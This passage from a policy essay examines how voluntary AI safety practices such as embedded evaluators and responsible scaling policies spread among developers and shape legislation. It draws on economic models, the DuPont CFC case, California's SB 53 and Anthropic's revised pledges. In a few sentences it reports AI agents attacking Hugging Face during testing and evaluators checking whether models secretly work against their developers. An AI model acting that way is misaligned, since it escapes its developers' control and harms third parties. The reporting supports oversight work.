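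METR's arrangement, announced on 15 October, comes much closer to the pledge. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was redacted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

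No other evaluator at Anthropic has comparable rights so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture's role was still at an early stage in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Critics such as David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

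OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, and each of its four assessors has a separate task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developers.
- METR examines OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
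- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These are serious organisations, and OpenAI is showing them source code, unreleased models and training data. The programme still falls well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. METR's assignment is narrower than the one it proposed. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its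 own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of the original idea.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Google, Meta and xAI appear to have made no pledge of employee-like access. Under the White House accord, all three are due to hire an external auditor by the end of December, but an auditor could inspect a company's controls without that access. By June 2026 Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had let an outside group, METR, test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for a report on the danger of AI agents acting against the companies that built them; xAI did not take part.

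### Copying or a common cause

Rivals may adopt the same practice because one influenced the other, or because something else influenced them all. The developers had to satisfy the same governments and saw the same incidents. They also had many people in common. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and METR had helped both companies try out informal safety tests before release, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR's parent organisation at the time published its own case for responsible scaling policies in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its policy. OpenAI could just as easily have taken the idea from METR as from Anthropic.

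Companies responding to a common cause should act at about the same time and in different forms, whereas copying should produce a leader, a follower and some shared detail that the follower had no particular reason to invent. The evidence on safety frameworks is mixed. Anthropic published first, by three months, and the later frameworks share its method of triggering tests by growth in effective computation. But several developers had promised President Joe Biden in July 2023 to publish safety reports on their most powerful models. Britain asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its summit that November, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Most developers would probably have published something by 2025 whatever Anthropic did. It is less clear that they would have included conditions for stopping, for which Anthropic and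 METR had supplied a model.

Altman's promise in September 2026 looks more like copying. He made it the day Amodei's essay appeared and adopted its unusual standard of employee-like access. Outside researchers had already worked inside OpenAI, but only for six days in total, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) attributes both companies' wider use of evaluators to the incidents. Those incidents help explain why both men wanted to offer something, but not why they offered the same thing within hours of each other.

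OpenAI's actual programme is harder to credit to Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement linked it to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. California had just sued, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced the company to act. The programme's terms also fit this reading, since short, separate assessments match the accord's call for an "external auditor or evaluator" better than they match Altman's pledge. Amodei's example seems to have produced the pledge, while the government and the courts had more influence on what OpenAI delivered.

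Meta did not make a similar pledge even though it had disclosed a testing incident of its own, as Mascellino notes, so incidents alone were not enough. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta had also held back in June, when the White House pressed it to submit its models for government review as OpenAI and Google already did. In that case officials applied the pressure directly rather than waiting for recruits or customers to do so. Talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a common testing body also began without any example from Anthropic. They grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which cites CNN.

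With so few companies, such comparisons can only suggest an answer. Dated internal documents would be better evidence. A plan for embedded evaluators drafted at OpenAI before 12 September, for example, would show that Amodei's essay changed little except the timing of the announcement. Recruitment records could test his story about candidates by showing whether rivals changed a practice after losing people over it, and how many of those people had given the same reason. Neither kind of record appears to be public.

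### Leading the race in order to slow it

Mowshowitz and other critics object that a company has to stay near the frontier for its rivals to care what it does. To stay there, it must build ever more capable models, which pushes its rivals to do the same. They argue that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think they justify encouraging the race to superintelligence.

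Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". But he argues that a sizable number of developers will build the technology anyway, and that its dangers depend heavily on how they build it. A company that develops and publishes good safeguards can make everyone's models safer than they would be if that company did not exist. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he believes Anthropic's record supports him, despite its mistakes.

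Gan's simulation gives a rough idea of what the strategy has to achieve. In the simulation, adding a third lab to the race raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, and every lab has to increase its safety work fivefold to bring the chance back to about 53%. A lab that joined the race to improve it would have to bring about that whole increase just to offset the risk it added by joining. This comparison assumes that the third place would otherwise have stayed empty. If a less careful company would have taken it, the race would have had three labs anyway, and any improvement the careful lab spread to the others would be a gain.

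Nobody can observe what the industry would be like without Anthropic, but METR's November report gives some idea of how fast the company is moving. According to Scripps News, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI capability, in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR attributes much of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. It also acknowledges disagreement within its team, and Anthropic's redactions limited what it could publish. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

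Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. He offers this in support of the strategy, but Mowshowitz uses it to argue that Anthropic could set its example from second place and put less pressure on everyone else. It is uncertain how much influence Anthropic would lose by dropping back. Amodei's account of the recruits would be useful initial evidence if he said which practices had spread while Anthropic was behind.

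## How one developer's practice moves governments, towards law or away from it

A careful company's practice can also push legislators towards a law in three ways. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities shows that testing is affordable, which weakens the claim that a rule would ruin the industry. Its published safety framework supplies definitions and procedures that legislative staff can copy into a bill. The company can speak up for the bill, which gives the sponsors an ally in the industry they want to regulate.

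Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic "aims to lead by example". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company's purpose includes showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Such an example can move governments towards law, but it moves them away if it convinces legislators that the companies already have the problem under control. Economists who study pollution have modelled both outcomes.

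### When restraint invites a law

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, asks why a firm would exceed the legal standard and then welcome a stricter one. In his model, two firms sell the same product. Each can use a dirty technology or a clean one that usually costs more, and one firm, the leader, can run the clean technology more cheaply than its rival. Both firms know what the clean technology costs, but the government does not. The government wants to require it only if the cost is low, and at first doubts that it is.

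The table restates one of Denicolò's numerical examples, with each firm's ordinary profit set to 100.

| | Both firms stay dirty | Only the leader cleans up | A law makes both clean up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean technology is cheap | Leader 100, rival 100 | Leader 100, rival 100 | Leader 156, rival 25 |
| Clean technology is expensive | Leader 100, rival 100 | Leader 56, rival 127 | Leader 127, rival 14 |

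The leader earns more under the law in both rows, because the law hurts its rival more. It would therefore say that cleaning up is cheap whether or not that were true, so the government learns nothing from the claim. The government learns more if the leader cleans up before the law requires it. The leader loses nothing by doing so if the technology is cheap. If it is expensive, the leader gives up about 44 before the law passes and gains only about 27 in an equally long period afterwards, so it would go first only if the time after the law counted for at least 1.65 times as much as the time before. Below that ratio, only a leader with cheap technology goes first, so the government can take early adoption as proof that cleaning up is cheap and bind the rival too.

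Above that point, a leader with expensive technology has a reason to bluff by adopting it early. Suppose the government thinks there is a 20% chance that the technology is cheap and favors regulating only if that chance is above 50%. If a leader with expensive technology bluffs one time in four, early adoption raises the government's estimate to 50%, and the government is undecided. It will sometimes pass the law, and some of those laws will do more harm than good.

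A firm with low costs may also prefer to hide them. In *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, regulators can be more lenient with some firms than with others, and a firm that visibly cleans up risks losing that leniency and becoming a target.

Denicolò's model only partly fits frontier AI. Anthropic has years of practice in safety testing, so a testing law would probably cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Critics who accuse it of regulatory capture have the same advantage in mind. But a demonstration is evidence only about what the company has done. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build the next one is weak evidence of what the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would cost. The government in Denicolò's model is also uncertain only about the cost of the rule, whereas American legislators disagree about the danger too.

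### When restraint keeps a law away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) point out in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that people who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby. Firms can deter them by fixing enough of the problem that the rest is not worth a campaign.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 4. If the firms voluntarily provide a benefit of slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so nobody campaigns. If the campaign would cost 8, the firms need to provide only a little over 2 to prevent it.

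In this simple version the public does no worse than it would have done by campaigning, since 10 minus 4 is 6 and 10 minus 8 is 2. The firms do better, since otherwise they would not act voluntarily. Forestalling a law can therefore be a fair bargain, as long as the firms cannot take back what they gave once campaigners stop pressing for a law. That condition is harder to meet for an AI developer, which can rewrite its safety policy in an afternoon, than for a factory, which will probably keep a filter it has installed.

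Maxwell and colleagues found some support for their theory in records of toxic chemical releases. They used the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when that threat grew.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) provides more direct evidence. Its experiments tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

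An example is therefore more likely to lead to a law when it comes from a single firm that would gain from the law and asks for it. It is more likely to prevent one when the whole industry joins in and campaigning is expensive. So a successful race to the top could make a law less likely, because legislators may see less need to require a practice if Anthropic has persuaded every rival to adopt it.

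### DuPont and the ozone layer

Both motives were at work in the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat. Meanwhile it lobbied for delay, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

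Johnson Wax, a maker of household products that bought CFCs for its aerosols, set the first influential example in 1975 when it announced that it would stop using them. Other large brands followed, and federal agencies then proposed to phase out most aerosol uses. These changes left DuPont with spare capacity and poor margins, while European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

In 1980 DuPont helped to organise an alliance of producers and users against wider restrictions on CFCs, and then stopped funding research into substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 led the company to reconsider. Its managers saw strict American rules coming, and in September 1986 DuPont backed international limits. They expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, so only governments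 could create a market for them, and few firms had the skill to compete in it. A hostile Greenpeace case study, *Du Pont*, quotes the director of the company's Freon division describing the commercial opportunity in the coming restrictions.

Denicolò cites DuPont as a firm that behaved like the leader in his model, but the order of events fits less well. DuPont was still selling CFCs in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years and preferred the treaty to faster cuts under American law. That behaviour is closer to forestalling. Smith (1998) gives a more favourable account, in which DuPont lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a quick agreement and then for a stronger one. In both accounts, the company asked for rules before it set an example.

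DuPont set the example on 24 March 1988, when it called for a total phase-out of CFCs. Three weeks earlier, its chairman had said that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. An international panel had since reported larger ozone losses than scientists expected. Three senators had also recently written to remind DuPont of its promise from the 1970s. The company denied that their letter had any effect, but its officials visited several senators to explain the new policy and did not visit the one who had instigated the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency called the announcement "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes would soon be available. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the industry's new position critical to the 1990 decision to end production by 2000.

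DuPont could not control what followed. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs and restricted several of the substitutes the company had been relying on.

DuPont had a new product to sell once the law took the old one off the market, and the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. An AI developer that asks for slower progress, by contrast, is asking to delay the sale of its own next product.

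### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The first major American bill on frontier models reached California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in the summer of 2024. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules instead of the states. Elon Musk supported the bill.

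In July Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, objecting among other things to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of its requests. In August the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks, and sixteen companies had signed the Seoul commitments four months earlier. These examples were not enough to get a demanding law enacted, but the veto is also poor evidence that voluntary promises prevented one, because Newsom objected mainly to the bill's design.

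He then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more disclosure, outside checks and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, along these lines. The bill mainly required developers to publish a safety framework, which most of the leading ones had already done.

That July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) made a similar proposal for national, state or international rules. It points to Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, and to similar policies at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, as existing versions of the document a law should require. A legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models grew more powerful. On 8 September Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

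In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's voluntary code of practice. Technology trade groups also opposed the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and OpenAI and Meta then spoke well of it.

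SB 53 benefited from a voluntary example. It was hard to claim that developers couldn't afford to publish a framework, legislators had working documents to draw on, and a leading developer backed the bill without the doubts it had expressed the year before. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because the experts' report also gave Newsom political cover. The text also influenced other states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, agreed to sign the RAISE Act that December after legislators accepted changes that brought it closer to California's law.

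The easiest law to build from existing practice is one that requires little more than companies already do. SB 53, for example, left out the audits and the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. A company can also keep its compliance document separate from its real policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that companies will write a document to satisfy the law and set out their actual intentions in another.

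### From disclosure to the power to block a model

In July 2025 Anthropic wanted "lightweight and flexible" rules, and warned that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because testing methods went out of date within months. Eleven months later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency alone was no longer enough, and called for independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted mandatory tests instead of the voluntary scheme that Trump had just ordered.

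Amodei gives two reasons for the change, one political and one based on evidence. In the essay that accompanied the proposal, he explains that most policymakers and companies would previously accept only a hands-off approach, so safety advocates, including Anthropic, concentrated on measures such as transparency laws that would help governments act later. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he also had not considered the risks clear enough for precise rules until Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws, showed what a frontier model could do. He now compares the inspections he wants with those for aircraft.

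Amodei says stronger rules became possible because the danger had grown and the government had become more receptive. Neither reason depends on Anthropic having shown that testing is cheap. If he is right, Anthropic's earlier example mattered mainly because it had prepared some of the machinery those rules would use.

By early November Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as an early private draft that borrows language from California's AI laws. Developers had written frameworks, California had then required them by law, and now a developer was proposing some of California's language for federal law.

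*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's essay of 30 November, combines the two remedies, law and voluntary example. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. He also describes the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily, which he calls a demonstration of the company's belief in these principles. The essay also came at a good time to address legislators. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic was preparing for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January.

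Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports these details and adds that Amodei presents the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Investors took the news calmly. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little. If they were right, the delay is weak evidence of how the company would behave when restraint was expensive. They may also have expected a law that would hurt rivals more than Anthropic, as in Denicolò's model, or have had other reasons to buy that day. Legislators would learn more if Anthropic published how much revenue the delay had cost and what safety work it had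 made possible. They could then judge whether a smaller or poorer developer could afford the same rule.

The essay did not satisfy everyone who wants regulation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a ban, but like DuPont, he cannot be sure that Congress will stop where he wants if it acts on his request.

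### OpenAI changes course, and money flows both ways

OpenAI made the clearest attempt to replace law with voluntary cooperation. In March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership between the government and AI companies that would give the companies relief from state AI bills. It used the same reasoning in its letter on SB 53 that August.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, as Reuters reported. It had wanted Washington to take the lead since 2024, so only the word "mandatory" was new. Amodei's first essay on pacing cannot have prompted the call, because it appeared three days later. Anthropic's proposal in June may have had some influence. But two weeks before the call, OpenAI, METR and others had published their reports on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and under that scrutiny OpenAI had little to gain by defending voluntary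 rules.

By then, political donors had been funding both sides of the debate over AI law for a year. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started with commitments of more than $100 million and favours a single national approach to AI over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but OpenAI's president was still helping to fund a campaign against a leading sponsor of AI safety law.

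Meta created its own super PACs, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates in both parties who favour AI safeguards.

On these early figures, the groups that Anthropic's money was meant to counter had about eight times as much, though the figures are opening commitments, not totals for the 2026 campaign. Donations can help elect a bill's supporters without providing evidence of what compliance would cost. In Denicolò's model, the leader wants the law whether compliance is cheap or expensive, so a donation shows only that it wants the law.

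### Does a promise give governments a reason to wait?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, addressed this worry in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first one. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* he argues that such policies cannot replace regulation, because some companies will not adopt them, oversight will probably be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than developers will volunteer.

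Christiano nevertheless expected the policies to make good regulation more likely. They show officials what companies can already do, give companies and officials practice in procedures that a law would need, and make it more respectable to say that development might have to pause. He acknowledged that he was not a policy expert and wrote that he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

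Christiano's argument depends on what would have happened without voluntary policies. He had mostly seen people propose them where the likely alternative was to do less, not to pass a law, so in those cases a promise would not displace legislation. One reader replied that the public would hear "responsible scaling" as an assurance that it was safe to push ahead. Christiano had already conceded in the post that the name might be wrong, because it could give people a false sense of security.

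The events of the next three years bear out part of his case. SB 53 made a voluntary practice compulsory, and the wording reached New York and then Anthropic's federal draft. But SB 53 did not pass until two years after the first framework, and the demanding proposals of 2026 followed Mythos and the hacking incidents more closely than they followed any company's policy. Voluntary practice gave legislators something to enact once they had decided to act, but it seems to have contributed much less to that decision.

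The opposite worry, that voluntary promises reduce demand for regulation, is strongest where companies offer them in exchange for relief from law, as OpenAI did in 2025, or where all the companies make them together. The White House accord is uncomfortably close to the arrangement that most reduced that demand in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. Six leading companies signed it at once, and the president who sponsored it prefers self-policing. Anthropic's steps are harder to mistake for a solution, since they do not bind its rivals and Amodei warns in the same essay against trusting self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

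The accord's signatories could reduce the danger by telling the new Congress that their promises are no reason to delay a law. If some of them cite the accord to oppose a binding bill, legislators will have good reason to treat the accord as an attempt to prevent binding law.

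## Whether voluntary promises hold when they become costly

A company can easily keep a promise to test its models or publish a framework while doing so takes little time or money. Legislators deciding whether to rely on such promises need to know what companies do when keeping one means losing time, money or customers. Researchers have scored how well the companies kept their promises to governments, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic faced several decisions in which caution meant losses of this kind.

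### The promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, but xAI and Mistral did not sign. The signatories promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws, to protect unreleased models from theft and to report publicly what their models could do.

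In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies. They used the White House's wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones. For each, a company scored 1 if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if the documents were missing or inadequate. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

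The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple came last with 4 (13%). The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores came from things these companies would have done without promising anything.

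The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who obtains them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and the average was about 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show they shared non-public safety information with the government.

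All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Their average score for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures was 92%, but many got full marks because they made no models that generate either.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company with a zero for security may be guarding its models well but keeping the details secret. The scoring can also be lenient. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Documents from 2024 also could not have shown whether OpenAI, the top scorer, would keep its agents contained during the tests of July 2026.

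### Grades in 2026 and the Seoul commitments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all AI. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators within an area. The table shows some of the grades for the six main Western developers beside their White House scores.

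| | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks | Index, plans for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google | 77% | C | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. None had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helped people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff were using the system widely before outsiders had finished testing it. This gap was serious because agents under test inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later.

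The index measures broken promises less directly than the White House study does. Some indicators reward conduct that no company had promised, such as answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. The institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

One part of the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because the promised safety frameworks were due by February 2025. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that companies had fallen short (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, press release, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Sixteen companies originally signed the commitments, and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) both count twelve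 companies with published frameworks. Mistral, one of the original signatories, had still not published one in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

The other main Seoul promise, to hold back any model whose risks exceeded the company's own thresholds, could be much more expensive to keep. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Few of their thresholds are numerical, so outsiders would find it hard to prove a breach of the remaining pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have a durable replacement.

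### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known of these pledges in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

The policy always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace how it changed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also have to make the case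 for regulation to the American government.

The policy changed Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It did so even though its tests could not show for certain that any model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic kept its promise, but earlier that month it had made the promise somewhat easier to keep by narrowing the matching security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that the dangers at this level did not justify protection against such insiders.

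On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Existing protections stay on the first list. Much stronger security, of the kind needed against hackers working for governments, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also replaced the general pledge to pause with three conditional commitments:

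- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close to one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will do at least as well and will delay until it can.
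- If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race where at least one serious rival is careless. Yet a pledge to pause would matter most in that situation, which is also Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its earlier pledge. Williams and Freund observe that the company used to start with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals did less, but now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

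In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It will also publish safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grade its own progress towards them. An outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

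### The case for the rewrite and against it

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests had often failed to show whether a model was over a threshold, so they gave other companies and governments little reason to act. The political climate had turned against safety regulation. And a single company might be unable to build the protections that later models would need. On the last point it cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

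Competition made all three problems worse. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

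Anthropic said it had introduced the May 2025 protections at a reasonable cost. It expected the next ones to be much more expensive, and changed the policy before it had to build them. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals raced ahead, had not yet happened. The change is therefore evidence that even a company with an unusually strong public commitment to safety may withdraw a promise because of the expected cost of keeping it.

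Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what it will do to a promise it would have escaped through a footnote. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to stop. But they worry that other companies will drop their own pledges without adding disclosure. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic did so four months later, in its June proposal.

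Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer value AI developers' safety promises at all. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had expressly warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepts that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

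Karnofsky is right about what the text says, but his defence weakens the case for relying on such documents. The promise looked firmer than it was, and it influenced recruits, rivals and legislators.

Anthropic has kept adjusting the policy. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations outside the three commitments. In both April and July it revised the threshold for AI that automates research, which according to the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the February version, a model crossed this threshold and counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled does not show that a model had crossed the threshold, because the estimate used a later baseline and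 was not a test for it. Even a doubling of the company's pace leaves room for argument about whether the conditions for a delay exist, and the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

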